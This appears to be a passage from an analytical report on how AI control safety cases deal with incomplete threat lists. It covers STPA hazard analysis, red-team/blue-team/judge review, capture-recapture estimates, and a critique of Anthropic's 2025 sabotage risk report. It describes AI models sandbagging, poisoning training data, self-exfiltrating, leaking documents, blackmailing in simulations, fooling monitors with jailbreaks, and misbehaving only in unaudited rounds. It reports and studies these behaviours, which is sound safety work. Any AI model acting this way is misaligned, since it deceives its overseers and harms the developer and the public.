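|---|---|---|
| Losses | The judgement of the people responsible | Harm to people outside the company |
| Hazards | In Mylius's case, an existing threat model | A dangerous state that the threat model omits |
| Control actions | The diagram | The actions of anyone the diagram omits |
| Unsafe control actions | Four questions about every control action | A second way for an action to cause harm, once the analyst has found one |
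| Loss scenarios | Structured questions about causes | A cause that nobody suggests |

The hazards are the weakest point of the analysis. Mylius assumes that someone has already produced a threat model and takes his 18 hazards from it. STPA can find new pathways to those hazards, but its later steps won't add a hazard that the threat model omits. He also includes only losses to the company, although he notes that a full analysis might consider other stakeholders and add, for example, harm to national security.

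Anything missing from the diagram is generally missing from the result too, but Mylius's own example contains a partial exception. Research leaders help to delay the shutdown even though they are not among his 14 entities, because an analyst who asks why an action went wrong can bring in causes from outside the diagram. Their absence from the diagram still means that nobody asks the four questions about the leaders' own orders, such as an order to restart the agent too early. The analysis could entirely miss an employee who isn't in the diagram, such as a technician whom the agent recruits as an accomplice.

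A second analysis shows how much the results depend on who draws the diagram. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. Its diagram has only three controllers and seven control actions. It also lists six losses, four of which closely match Mylius's. The other two are breaches of the company's ethical standards or safety policies, and loss of human control over its internal infrastructure or code. The last is central to AI control, but Mylius's list has no close equivalent.

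The two analyses cover somewhat different systems, and Mylius commented on the later one, so comparing them is not a reliable test of whether analysts agree. But Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same sources would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which let others inspect the analysts' judgements but still depend on those judgements. They call their results "exploratory rather than exhaustive".

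Where the two diagrams contain the same action, the results are similar. For example, Carlucci and colleagues also identify a shutdown that comes too late, which they attribute to slow decision procedures or delayed feedback. But none of their seven control actions is an instruction from one AI agent to another, so they do not use the four questions to examine what such an instruction could do.

Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios from just seven control actions in their diagram. These were too detailed to work with, so they had another instance of the model group them into about 30 general types, which they warn could have skewed which scenarios they considered. One type is a controller whose idea of a threat doesn't cover the harm that is occurring. This is a useful reminder that a threat list may be incomplete, but it doesn't help anyone work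 out which threat is missing.

Analysts can also look for gaps in the diagram. Carlucci and colleagues did this with a related method that starts from a written description of how an organisation intends to run a system. In developers' published frameworks and the relevant laws, they found four control actions that no named person or team was assigned to carry out, including pausing or restricting a model. They also found a named role that could expand a model's deployment but none that could reduce it. Companies may have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly. The method can still reveal a missing controller if the documents mention the action.

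They used a third method to look for harm that could arise from ordinary variation in how people and systems work. They found four patterns. In one, reviewers read the agent's explanation together with its code and so judge the code less independently. All four patterns lead to hazards already among the eight on their STPA list, so the third method added pathways but no new hazards.

If an omission remains after all this, an incident may expose it. Mylius points to a companion method for investigating accidents, which analysts have applied to the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. It uses the same kind of diagram as STPA, so investigators could start from the existing analysis, find the assumption that failed and trace it to the part of the safety case that needs revision.

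### STPA and a deliberate adversary

STPA was developed to prevent accidents, but it can also cover a hostile model. Mylius's analysis includes an agent that manipulates its auditor. Because STPA defines hazards in terms of worst-case conditions, a threat can stay on the list even if it would hardly ever arise by chance.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, note that engineers already use STPA on systems that contain people, who can also be deceptive. But they caution that deception by an AI may differ in kind because of its speed, its scale and the optimisation pressure behind it. Their study leaves out people who deliberately undermine the controls and collusion between AI agents in different systems. They also say they know of no hazard analysis technique that can guarantee finding every hazard.

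The diagram shows the channels that the designers intended, so it would not include any new channel that a hostile model opened. Mylius's threat list includes unauthorised communication channels as a hazard, but an analyst can't apply the four questions to a control action that nobody knows exists.

A hostile model could also combine failures that look minor on their own. With 24 control actions, the four questions give 96 prompts, and there are 4,560 possible pairs of prompts. Analysts can include several causes in one loss scenario, but answering the four questions doesn't require them to check the combinations.

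Security specialists have adapted STPA for deliberate attacks. In the adapted method, STPA-Sec, analysts focus on weaknesses in the system instead of external threats, so they don't need a complete list of attackers. But *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises it for paying too little attention to data confidentiality. This criticism is relevant to Mylius's case because the loss he analyses, the loss of intellectual property, is a breach of confidentiality. But he used ordinary STPA and named that loss at the start, so he didn't depend on the method to find it.

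Others have added an analysis of the attacker. *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA* (Altawairqi and Maarek, 2019) considers combining STPA with attack-defence trees, which set out an attacker's possible moves and the defender's responses. Carnegie Mellon University's *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026) pairs STPA-Sec with red teaming, in which a group adopts the adversary's point of view. These additions seem sensible for a control argument because a diagram of the system can show where its controls might fail, but not which failures a hostile model would exploit.

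### Ranking scenarios against a risk tolerance

STPA has no built-in ranking. Mylius suggests starting with the losses or hazards that matter most to the people responsible and analysing only the unsafe actions that lead to them. This narrows the analysis but may not rank what remains. Three of his four chosen actions are linked to the same 12 hazards, so counting hazards wouldn't separate them. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings because they lack the data to estimate how likely or severe each one is.

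*Threat Analysis to Identify Priorities* (Gomez, 2025) proposes a numerical method for setting priorities. Its example is an AI system that reviews evidence about new software and recommends whether to deploy it. The analyst first lists harmful impacts and hazards, which here means conditions or capabilities that could lead to harm, such as autonomy or a tendency to scheme. The analyst then combines hazards into scenarios that lead to those impacts. In Gomez's scenario, an AI that is self-aware, persuasive and in contact with a human decision-maker manipulates the deployment decision to expand its own power.

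The analyst sets a risk tolerance for the scenario, which in this example is a probability below 1%. To compare the scenario with the tolerance, the analyst breaks it into steps and estimates the likelihood of each from capability tests, experiments or expert judgement. Combining the estimates gives a range for the whole scenario. If the risk is too high, the analyst checks whether existing safeguards would reduce it enough. Gomez finds none that would make a material difference in the example, so the developer needs a new control. The analyst can then calculate how effective it has to be:

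required effectiveness = 1 − (risk tolerance / estimated risk)

Suppose a scenario has three steps with likelihoods of 50%, 40% and 50%, each given that the earlier steps have happened. The scenario then has a 10% chance of occurring, and a control must stop 90% of cases to reduce the risk to 1%. The scenarios whose risk most exceeds the level tolerated for them become the priorities. Gomez would also measure how many harmless outputs the control flags, so that the developer can weigh safety against false alarms.

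This procedure makes disagreements between experts easier to see than Greenblatt's ranking by judgement does, because each expert has to give a number for each step. But the result is sensitive to those numbers. If each likelihood in the example were one and a half times as high, the scenario would have a 34% chance of occurring, and a control that stopped 90% of cases would leave a risk of 3.4%. Gomez acknowledges that the estimates are inexact. Carlucci and colleagues are more pessimistic about quantifying loss of control because, they argue, there is no established way to break it into measurable steps, no catastrophic precedent from which to estimate frequencies, and no sufficiently mature test of what models are inclined to do.

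The ranking also depends on how the analyst divides the scenarios. A scenario with a 1.6% risk exceeds a 1% tolerance, but if the analyst splits it into two variants with a 0.8% risk each, both pass and neither becomes a priority. A tolerance for the total risk would prevent this.

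## A proposal that a red team extend the list

A hazard analysis depends on the people who draw the diagram, and they are not well placed to notice what they left out. A developer could ask a separate group to look for omissions. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) propose a process for the control part of a safety case about scheming, in which a red team argues that the safeguards are inadequate and the people responsible for the safeguards have to answer. They acknowledge that the process "has not been extensively tested in practice" and will probably need adapting.

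### Blue team, red team and judge

In this process, the blue team describes its control measures and argues that they would prevent unacceptable outcomes even if the model tried to subvert them. The red team argues the opposite and must propose at least one way for the model to cause an unacceptable outcome. A judge makes sure that the process is fair and thorough enough. Each round has four steps:

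1. The red team lists safety properties that it expects the model could violate despite the current measures. For the most important property, it proposes an attack strategy and tests that would show whether the model can violate it.
2. The blue team may object that the proposal is unfair. The judge decides whether the violation would be serious enough to invalidate the safety case, whether the tests are a good way to check for it, and whether the attack is fair. If any answer is no, the red team must make a new proposal.
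3. The red team runs the tests, and the judge evaluates the results.
4. If the judge finds the measures sufficient, the teams move on to the red team's next proposal. Otherwise the blue team has to change the measures, and a new round begins.

The process ends when the red team has no more proposals that the judge accepts. The developer can then deploy the model with the latest measures. The red team can keep making proposals after deployment, and the judge decides whether a new one is serious enough to pause or restrict the model's use, immediately or after further tests.

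In Clymer and colleagues' version of a control argument, the developer names the unacceptable outcomes and the red team looks for strategies that would cause them. Under this proposal, the red team chooses the safety properties, so it can add a missing outcome or pathway as well as a missing attack route. Because it can keep making proposals, it may find an omission after deployment without an accident revealing it first.

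### A monitor that keeps failing

In one of Balesni and colleagues' examples, a developer wants to use a model to monitor other models' outputs for misaligned behaviour. The red team suggests that a monitored model could fool the monitor with jailbreaks, inputs that make a model disregard its instructions. Some of the jailbreaks it tests succeed, so the blue team retrains the monitor to resist them. In the next round, the red team succeeds with disguised text, and the blue team retrains the monitor again. The red team then proposes another type of jailbreak, and the blue team offers to retrain the monitor once more.

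This time the judge rejects the offer. The pattern seems likely to repeat, so the blue team gets one month to find a strategy that resists all of it. If it can't, the developer will have to make a safety case that doesn't rely on this monitoring method.

The judge used the attacks the red team found as evidence about attacks nobody has proposed yet. A judge who considered only the listed attacks might have approved the monitor after another round of retraining, because the monitor would then have resisted everything on the list. The inference seems sound, but Balesni and colleagues give no rule for when a judge should draw it.

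### Completeness as an assumption

The process can make a threat list longer, but Balesni and colleagues assume that the list is complete rather than claim that the process makes it so. One of their conditions for a control argument is that the threat modelling behind the tests "must uncover all unacceptable outcomes". They recommend consulting a diverse set of experts and updating the analysis regularly, but say there is no agreed procedure for making sure the analysis is complete.

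The longest example from Balesni and colleagues shows how narrow the search can be. A company wants an AI agent to produce training data for other models, and the threat is that the agent will poison the data. The red team defeats two sets of monitoring measures. Under the third, an attack has about a 0.75% chance of success, which the judge accepts. All three rounds are about poisoned data because Balesni and colleagues chose to illustrate only one threat. But in their outline of the full safety case, they argue that the overall risk is acceptable if every *identified* risk is acceptable, which is true only if the unlisted risk is small. They explicitly claim that the data poisoning tests missed no significantly better strategy, but they make no similar claim about the list of threats.

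The judge can also keep an attack off the list. In another example, the judge twice rejects a proposed attack because other safeguards should leave the model unable to try it. Such rulings keep the tests realistic, but if the judge is wrong about the other safeguards, nobody will test the attack. Publishing the rejected proposals with the judge's reasons would help. Balesni and colleagues suggest incentives for both teams but none for the judge, whose rulings determine when the process ends.

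### When the red team finds nothing new

A red team may stop proposing threats because the list has no serious gaps, or because the team has run out of time or ideas. The more likely the team was to find a serious gap if one existed, the more reassuring it is that they found no more.

Let q be the probability, before the search, that the list has a serious gap, and let d be the probability that the red team would find such a gap. If the team finds nothing, and would never report a gap that didn't exist, the probability of a gap becomes:

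q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

Suppose q is 50%. If the team had a 90% chance of finding a gap, its failure to find one reduces the probability to about 9%. If it had only a 20% chance, the probability is still about 44%, so the developer has learned very little from the search.

Skill is the hardest part of d to establish. Balesni and colleagues say the red team must be better than the model at subverting the safeguards, but they know of no reliable way to show that it is. They think it may be better for now, largely for the reasons Clymer and colleagues give, which are inside knowledge, repeated attempts and AI help. They add that the team may have tools that the model lacks, and that the developer would probably catch a model after a failed attempt. Most of these advantages depend on time and access, so a team with one afternoon and a summary of the safeguards would have few of them.

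Red teams also help more with attack routes than with outcomes. A team can improve an attack by trying it repeatedly, but repetition won't help the team find an outcome it has never considered.

Red teams may also have a reason not to look too hard, because finding a flaw can delay deployment. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying the team more for finding bigger flaws, choosing members who hold no stock options in the developer, and including outsiders, such as people from government institutes. Outsiders are also less likely to have helped write the list. People who helped write it, or who read it before thinking about the problem themselves, may overlook the same threats that it omits. The red team could reduce this risk by writing its own list before it hears the blue team's argument.

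A developer could estimate d with a technique from software testing. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) recounts that Mills proposed in 1972 that developers plant artificial defects in a program and count how many the testers find. Similarly, a developer could withhold ten known threats from the red team. If the team names seven of them, its chance of finding a threat of that kind is roughly 70%. Its chance of finding a threat that nobody has thought of is probably lower. Critics of Mills's method similarly objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones.

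### Estimating how many threats are missing

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missing items without planting any. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If most of the second group have marks, the first catch must have included most of the population. Software engineers began using the method for inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Each inspector's search counts as a catch, and a defect that two inspectors find counts as a recapture. Applying the method to the threat list of an AI safety case would be a new use.

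Suppose two reviewers separately list threats. If n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of their lists and m is the number of threats on both, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one reviewer lists 12 threats and a second lists 10, with 8 threats on both lists. The second reviewer has found two-thirds of the first reviewer's threats. If the second reviewer also found two-thirds of all threats, then 10 is two-thirds of the total, and the total is 15. If only 5 threats were on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 24.

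| | 8 in common | 5 in common |
|---|---|---|
| Different threats found | 14 | 17 |
| Estimated total | 12 × 10 / 8 = 15 | 12 × 10 / 5 = 24 |
| Estimated number missing | 1 | 7 |

The reviewers whose lists overlap less have found more threats between them, but the estimate suggests that their combined list is less complete. A developer that looked only at the length of the list would conclude that it was more complete.

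Estimates from such short lists are imprecise. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) recommends giving a confidence interval instead of a single figure. With 5 threats in common, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval with an upper limit of about 32 threats, so anywhere from none to 15 could plausibly be missing.

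### Reviewers who think alike

The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all threats are equally easy to find. If the reviewers have had the same training, or ask the same language model for ideas, they will tend to name the same threats. This increases m and makes the estimate too low. In the extreme case, two reviewers submit identical lists of 12 threats, and the formula gives a total of 12, however many threats both of them overlooked.

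The estimate can be too low even if the reviewers never influence each other. For example, there might be 40 threats, 10 obvious and 30 obscure, with each reviewer having a 90% chance of finding any given obvious threat and a 10% chance of finding any given obscure one. On average, each would list 12 threats, with about 8.4 in common. The estimated total would then be about 17. The reviewers would have found about 16 between them, so the list would look almost complete even though about 24 threats were missing. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* describes the same problem in health records, where some people are more likely than others to appear on any list.

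Reviewers with different specialties can instead make the estimate too high. If a network security expert lists 12 threats and an expert on persuasion lists 10, with only one in common, the estimated total is 120. The small overlap mostly reflects their different fields. A developer should still want both experts, because together they will produce a longer list. For a safety case, overestimating the number of threats is safer than underestimating it.

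It is hard to tell which error has occurred. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites earlier work concluding that neither assumption can be tested directly. More reviewers help somewhat. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because checking whether two sources are independent requires a third.

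### Results from inspections and a clinic

Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on eight requirements documents whose defects they already knew. Six to eight software professionals at a NASA centre had inspected each document, which contained between 15 and 29 defects. The researchers grouped the inspectors into hypothetical teams of different sizes and compared six ways of estimating the total number of defects. The estimates were generally too low. No method was satisfactory for teams of fewer than four, and with three inspectors one of the steadier methods typically underestimated the total by 27%. The researchers recommend a method that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

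In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults, because software development does not fully meet its assumptions. In *Defect content estimation for two reviewers*, Wohlin, Petersson and colleagues (2001) warn that reliable estimates are difficult or even impossible with few reviewers. The two-reviewer example is therefore useful for explaining the method, but a developer should not base a deployment decision on so few reviewers. Balesni and colleagues' process would also need to change, because a single red team that works together produces only one list. At least four members would have to make separate lists before they met.

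A threat list is more like a list of hazards in a hospital than a list of defects in a document. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran two workshops on the same blood-thinning clinic. Each had five participants from similar jobs but used a different method of hazard analysis. One group listed 61 risks and the other 72, and each found less than half of the other's risks. Together they found about 110. Potts and colleagues estimated that there were 190 in total, which would mean both groups missed about 80.

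That figure depends heavily on what counts as the same risk. Two researchers who independently matched the lists agreed only moderately, and they eventually counted partial matches as half. With the simple formula, counting partial matches in full would reduce the estimate to about 150, while ignoring them would raise it to about 265. Reviewers of an AI threat list would face the same difficulty, since one might list "theft of weights" as a single threat while another splits it into three pathways.

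The two workshops also missed some of the same hazards. Both used the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, which covered only work under the clinic's direct control. Earlier investigations had identified communication with other health services as a key problem, but both lists largely omitted it. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles. Capture-recapture can't correct for hazards that a shared diagram leads every reviewer to ignore, so giving all the reviewers the same STPA diagram would make their agreement less informative.

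### From missing threats to unlisted risk

Even an accurate count of the missing threats would not measure their risk, because one missing threat may be more dangerous than seven others. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that estimates a probability instead. A developer tests an AI system on one task after another and records each new kind of failure. After every test, the method calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next task will reveal a kind of failure not seen before. The developer can check the limit as often as it likes and stop testing when the limit is low enough. Ordinary confidence limits don't allow this, because a developer that keeps checking may stop when the limit is misleadingly low by chance.

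Li and colleagues tried the method on records of real coding sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. With perfect labelling of failures, the method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to bring the limit below 10%. A 10% limit would be far too high for a catastrophic failure, but these were mostly everyday coding failures, and more tests could lower the limit.

The greater obstacle for a control argument is that the tests must represent later use. Li and colleagues can correct for a known difference between test tasks and real tasks. But they point out that if the chance of a new failure could change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, past trials would be no guide to future ones. A scheming model that can tell a test from real use could cause such a change by behaving well until the developer stops testing.

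## Anthropic's 2025 pilot report and its nine pathways

In October 2025, Anthropic published its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025) on its model Claude Opus 4, which staff and customers were already using. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was "very low, but not completely negligible". The threat list has nine pathways, which Anthropic argues are representative of the rest. It also argues that its evidence would cover a severe pathway that the list omits.

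### Purpose and scope

The pilot was practice for a future requirement of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The policy called for an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model passed a capability threshold that Opus 4 had not reached. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), this case had to identify "the most immediate and relevant risks" from models with misaligned goals, which is less than a complete list. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues call the document a risk report because it describes the existing level of risk, whereas "safety case" might imply that the model meets a level fixed in advance.

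Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. This definition excludes threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role, as well as milder forms of misalignment, such as flattering users or writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. The report only briefly covers harm that Claude might cause while working for ordinary customers, because Anthropic chose not to prioritise it. Anthropic adds that this harm would be hard to measure because customers can connect Claude to whatever tools they like.

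The exclusion of human intent is not clear-cut. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a human accomplice, in which case both the system and the accomplice would have harmful intentions. Whether this falls within Anthropic's scope depends on which of the two plays the central role. None of the nine pathways is about recruitment.

Bowman (2025), the report's lead author, says in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team had originally expected to make three largely independent arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that Anthropic would catch it if it tried. The third would have been a control argument. But models can already do "a lot of quite scary things" by simple means if nobody is monitoring them. The evidence about intentions could not rule out rare cases in which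 an unusual context makes a model depart from its normal behaviour. And no frontier developer had all the infrastructure that a convincing control argument would need. The team instead listed pathways and assembled whatever evidence applied to each.

### The pathways and their ratings

Each pathway ends in an intermediate outcome that could later lead to a catastrophe. Seven of the nine concern Anthropic's own use of the model. Anthropic expects to give Claude powerful tools and permissions before anyone else does. A model inside the company would also be close to large amounts of computing power and to the research that shapes future models.

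For each pathway, Anthropic roughly estimates how often the model would have to misbehave (frequency) and how difficult the hardest single action would be (complexity). It then rates the mitigating factors as weak, moderate or strong. Two factors recur throughout, monitoring and the model's lack of inclination (propensity) to misbehave this way.

| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Lack of propensity | Monitoring | Other moderate or strong factors |
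|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | High | Low | Strong | Weak | Limited dependence on AI for this research |
| 2. Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate | None |
| 3. Code backdoors to help future misaligned models | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate | Standard security |
| 4. Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | None |
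| 5. Leaks that sabotage the developer | Low | Low | Moderate | Weak | None |
| 6. Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | Low | High | Moderate | Strong | Limited stakes; security of the weights; limited ability to operate alone |
| 7. Persistent rogue internal deployment | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak | Limited ability to act on internal infrastructure |
| 8. Research sabotage at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate | Limited use of Claude there |
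| 9. Decision sabotage in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Limited use of Claude there |

The first two pathways show what the ratings mean. In diffuse sandbagging, the model writes buggy code or pursues unpromising ideas whenever the work is safety research. Each act is easy, but the model would have to do this very often without performing noticeably worse than on other work. Anthropic thinks this would be unlikely to more than triple the time an experiment takes, because people still take part in every critical stage. Targeted sabotage requires only a few actions, but the model would have to find a very important experiment that nobody will check closely. Anthropic tries not to rely heavily on any single result, which makes such experiments rarer.

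Anthropic does not describe choosing the pathways through a systematic procedure, such as a hazard analysis. Bowman recalls that the team argued about threat models and refined the list until they felt reasonably confident that ruling out these nine would rule out sabotage more broadly. Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and working with its reviewers led them to revise their threat models substantially. They don't say which pathways they added, merged or dropped, so an outsider can't tell whether the list had stabilized or would have kept changing with more work.

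Greenblatt's seven priorities provide a rough comparison. Both lists include rogue internal deployment, self-exfiltration, sandbagging and sabotaged research. Greenblatt also includes large-scale side effects such as hacking outsiders, but the Anthropic report has no pathway for these. The report covers manipulation only as influence on government decisions, although a model could also manipulate Anthropic's staff. Greenblatt doesn't list the leak pathway separately, but it would probably count as one of the other security failures.

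### The argument from representative pathways

Anthropic calls the nine pathways "sufficiently representative" of the risks it wants to address, meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance against catastrophic risk overall. It expects the overwhelming majority of the relevant risk to involve one of these pathways or a similar one that the same mitigating factors address.

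Calling the nine pathways "representative" suggests that they are a sample. A poll can represent a population because the pollster chooses people without regard to their opinions. Anthropic chose the pathways it found most salient, which are probably the ones it understands best, so a good result on those nine is weaker evidence about the others than a good result on nine random pathways would be. The evidence that the nine are enough is expert judgement. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that low risk on all nine would indicate low sabotage risk overall.

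Even if the judgement is right, it isn't enough, because the share of risk from unlisted pathways grows as defences against the listed ones improve. Suppose 95% of the risk initially came through the nine pathways. If the mitigations cut that part a hundredfold and left the rest unchanged, unlisted pathways would account for more than four-fifths of the remaining risk. The argument therefore depends on the mitigations also working against unlisted pathways.

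Readers can use the ratings to look for kinds of behaviour that the nine pathways don't cover. The grid below leaves out research sabotage at other developers, for which Anthropic gives no single rating.

| | Low complexity | Moderate complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequency | Leaks | | Targeted sabotage; code backdoors; self-exfiltration |
| Moderate frequency | | Poisoned training data | Rogue internal deployment |
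| High frequency | Diffuse sandbagging | Decision sabotage in governments | |

The empty cell at the bottom right isn't a concern, because a pathway that needed frequent and highly complex actions would be harder for the model than anything on the list. The other two empty cells are next to leaks. An agent that talked one engineer out of an important safety check, for instance, might need only a few actions of moderate difficulty. Leaks are the only listed pathway rated low in one respect and low or moderate in the other, so the list is thinnest in this part of the grid. An empty cell doesn't prove that the list omits a serious pathway, since the ratings are rough and some combinations may contain no serious threats.

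### The argument from shared mitigations

In a passage headed "Other Pathways", Anthropic declines to argue that its "limited taxonomy of risks is sufficient" and says the space of such risks is not deeply understood. It instead makes what it calls a narrower claim, that for any sabotage pathway that poses severe risks, one can argue from the report's evidence that the pathway is largely mitigated. This claim is narrower because it doesn't require the list to be complete, but it is also more ambitious in one way, because it covers every severe pathway, including those nobody has thought of.

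Such a claim needs evidence about the model in general. Anthropic offers three:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that require more than tens of minutes of autonomous action.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or otherwise cover its tracks, even when someone instructs it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that are stable across interactions, although it may still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts.

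The same reasoning applies to an unlisted pathway that requires a long and difficult plan, because it doesn't depend on what the plan is for. According to the first claim, Opus 4 would probably make mistakes along the way, since it sometimes got two-digit arithmetic wrong and tried to receive payments into accounts it had imagined. According to the second, its mistakes or its written reasoning would reveal what it was doing. After just a handful of clear attempts, Anthropic could withdraw the model from important work, modify it or monitor it much more closely.

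An unlisted pathway could require easy actions in thousands of separate conversations. Opus 4 starts each conversation afresh, so it would need the same hidden aim every time, which is unlikely given the third claim. Anthropic's audit of Opus 4 used well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human interaction, and found no coherent hidden goals. In two earlier exercises, similar methods had detected the misbehaviour that researchers deliberately trained into models.

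Neither line of reasoning rules out a pathway that requires only a few simple actions. To illustrate the third claim's caveat with invented numbers, suppose that people use a model in 100,000 sessions and something throws it off its normal behaviour in one of every 10,000. About ten sessions will go wrong, each in its own way. Ten unconnected sessions can't bring about an outcome that requires hundreds of coordinated actions. But if one session is enough, and each misaligned session has a one-in-fifty chance of leading to the harmful act, the chance that it happens at least once is about 18%.

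The tests behind the second claim support the same conclusion. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks, a model tries to complete a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. When the monitor could read its extended thinking (the reasoning it writes before it answers), Opus 4 never succeeded, because it kept mentioning the side task there. With extended thinking off and nowhere to reason privately, it succeeded 17% of the time. Extended thinking is most likely to expose a model that needs to reason through a harmful act, and a simple act may not require any reasoning.

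In another test, the model played a game that it could win only by misbehaving at least once, but never in a round that the overseers audited. When the audited rounds looked like the others and Opus 4 could not reason in writing first, it lost every game of 500 rounds or more. When the audited rounds contained recognisable test questions and the others contained real users' messages, it won 75% of games of 5,000 rounds. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had won 6%. Anthropic notes that the two kinds of message were easy to tell apart, but still calls the improvement concerning. The game requires good timing rather than a complex plan, so the result is relevant to the pathways that the three claims cover least well.

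Anthropic acknowledges that the three claims give strong reassurance about harm that requires extended, reliable execution and less about harm from one-off actions. It also says the general evidence is not sufficient on its own even for the most salient pathways, so it analyses each of them individually. This is a problem for the argument from shared mitigations, because an unlisted pathway is covered only by the general evidence. If that evidence is insufficient for the pathways Anthropic knows about, Anthropic needs a reason to think that unknown ones are easier to rule out.

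The three claims could also fail together. The audit is credible partly because a model poor at deception could not behave well throughout hundreds of simulated tests while hiding other aims. If Anthropic has underestimated the model's ability to deceive, the evidence about the model's goals is weaker too. Lack of propensity is a mitigating factor for every pathway in the table, so a single error would raise the estimated risk of all nine and the risk of any pathway the list omits.

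### The leak pathway as a test

One way to test the argument from shared mitigations is to suppose a listed pathway had been left out and ask how well the remaining evidence would cover it. For most of the nine, it would do so reasonably well. If Anthropic had never thought of poisoned training data or sabotaged government decisions, its evidence against stable dangerous goals would still have counted strongly against both pathways. Monitoring for rogue internal deployment is weak, but that pathway requires highly complex actions, which the model's unreliability makes less likely to succeed.

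The answer is different for leaks, the pathway in which Opus 4 puts internal documents, technical methods or code on the open internet. The model already has access to the information, so it doesn't need a long plan. A leak does damage even if people immediately trace it to the model, so the model doesn't have to hide what it did. It can also leak the information within a single conversation, and Anthropic can't rule out rare, isolated misbehaviour of that kind.

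Monitoring helps less here as well. For most kinds of research sabotage, Anthropic can catch a small share of attempts and undo the harm, but nobody can recall a published document. Anthropic describes some precautions, such as requiring users to approve unfamiliar commands, but says it did not apply them consistently enough to provide much assurance. Its leak investigations are more useful against a slow series of small leaks than against a single large one. Customer data is fairly well protected, but most technical staff can collect a substantial amount of other sensitive information, and so could an agent with their permissions.

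The most specific reassurance comes from a small experiment in which Anthropic gave Opus 4 instructions like those in its coding tool, Claude Code, and let it discover documents that appeared to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer. Anthropic ran 11 scenarios ten times each, and Opus 4 never sent the data out. If all 110 runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate would be about 2.7%. If the ten runs of a scenario always turned out alike, there would be only 11 independent results and the limit would be about 24%. Neither figure applies directly to ordinary work, in which a model would seldom find such documents.

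Anthropic might well not have run this experiment if leaks had been missing from the list. The general claims would have remained, and so would an audit in which Opus 4 sometimes emailed the press or the police about serious wrongdoing in simulated companies. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes other simulations, in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets. In one scenario, a competitor asked an AI agent at a military contractor for confidential blueprints. The Decoder reports that every model leaked the data in at least some situations, even when it faced no threat to itself. These experiments show that the right context can be enough to trigger a leak, but not how often a model would leak in practice, because the researchers deliberately closed off the harmless options.

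Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, from April 2026, describes a real but minor example. An early version of a later model was preparing code-related material for an employee and posted it publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, against the employee's intent. Anthropic classes this as reckless. The model needed no complex plan to post the material, and nothing in the description suggests that it wanted to harm the company.

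Anthropic could reply that leaks are not a counterexample, because its claim covers only pathways that pose severe risks. It considers leaks the least well-mitigated pathway and the most likely to lead to a significant incident, but also the furthest from direct catastrophic harm. A leak contributes to catastrophe only by weakening Anthropic, and that raises catastrophic risk only if Anthropic's work reduces it on balance. A reader who doubts that it does might remove leaks from the list.

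This reply protects the conclusion about Opus 4 from the leak pathway. To protect it from unlisted pathways, Anthropic would also have to show that whatever a model can do in a few simple steps falls far short of catastrophe. Shlegeris's best candidate for a catastrophe in few actions was sabotage of a successor's alignment. Anthropic addresses one version of this, arguing that poisoning a successor's training data would take far more data than a model can produce in a single conversation, at least without further sabotage such as tampering with a widely used internal tool. That is a good reason to rate the pathway as moderately complex, but Anthropic could give that reason only because it had thought of the pathway. Anthropic offers no general argument that simple acts have limited consequences.

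### Ranking and conditions

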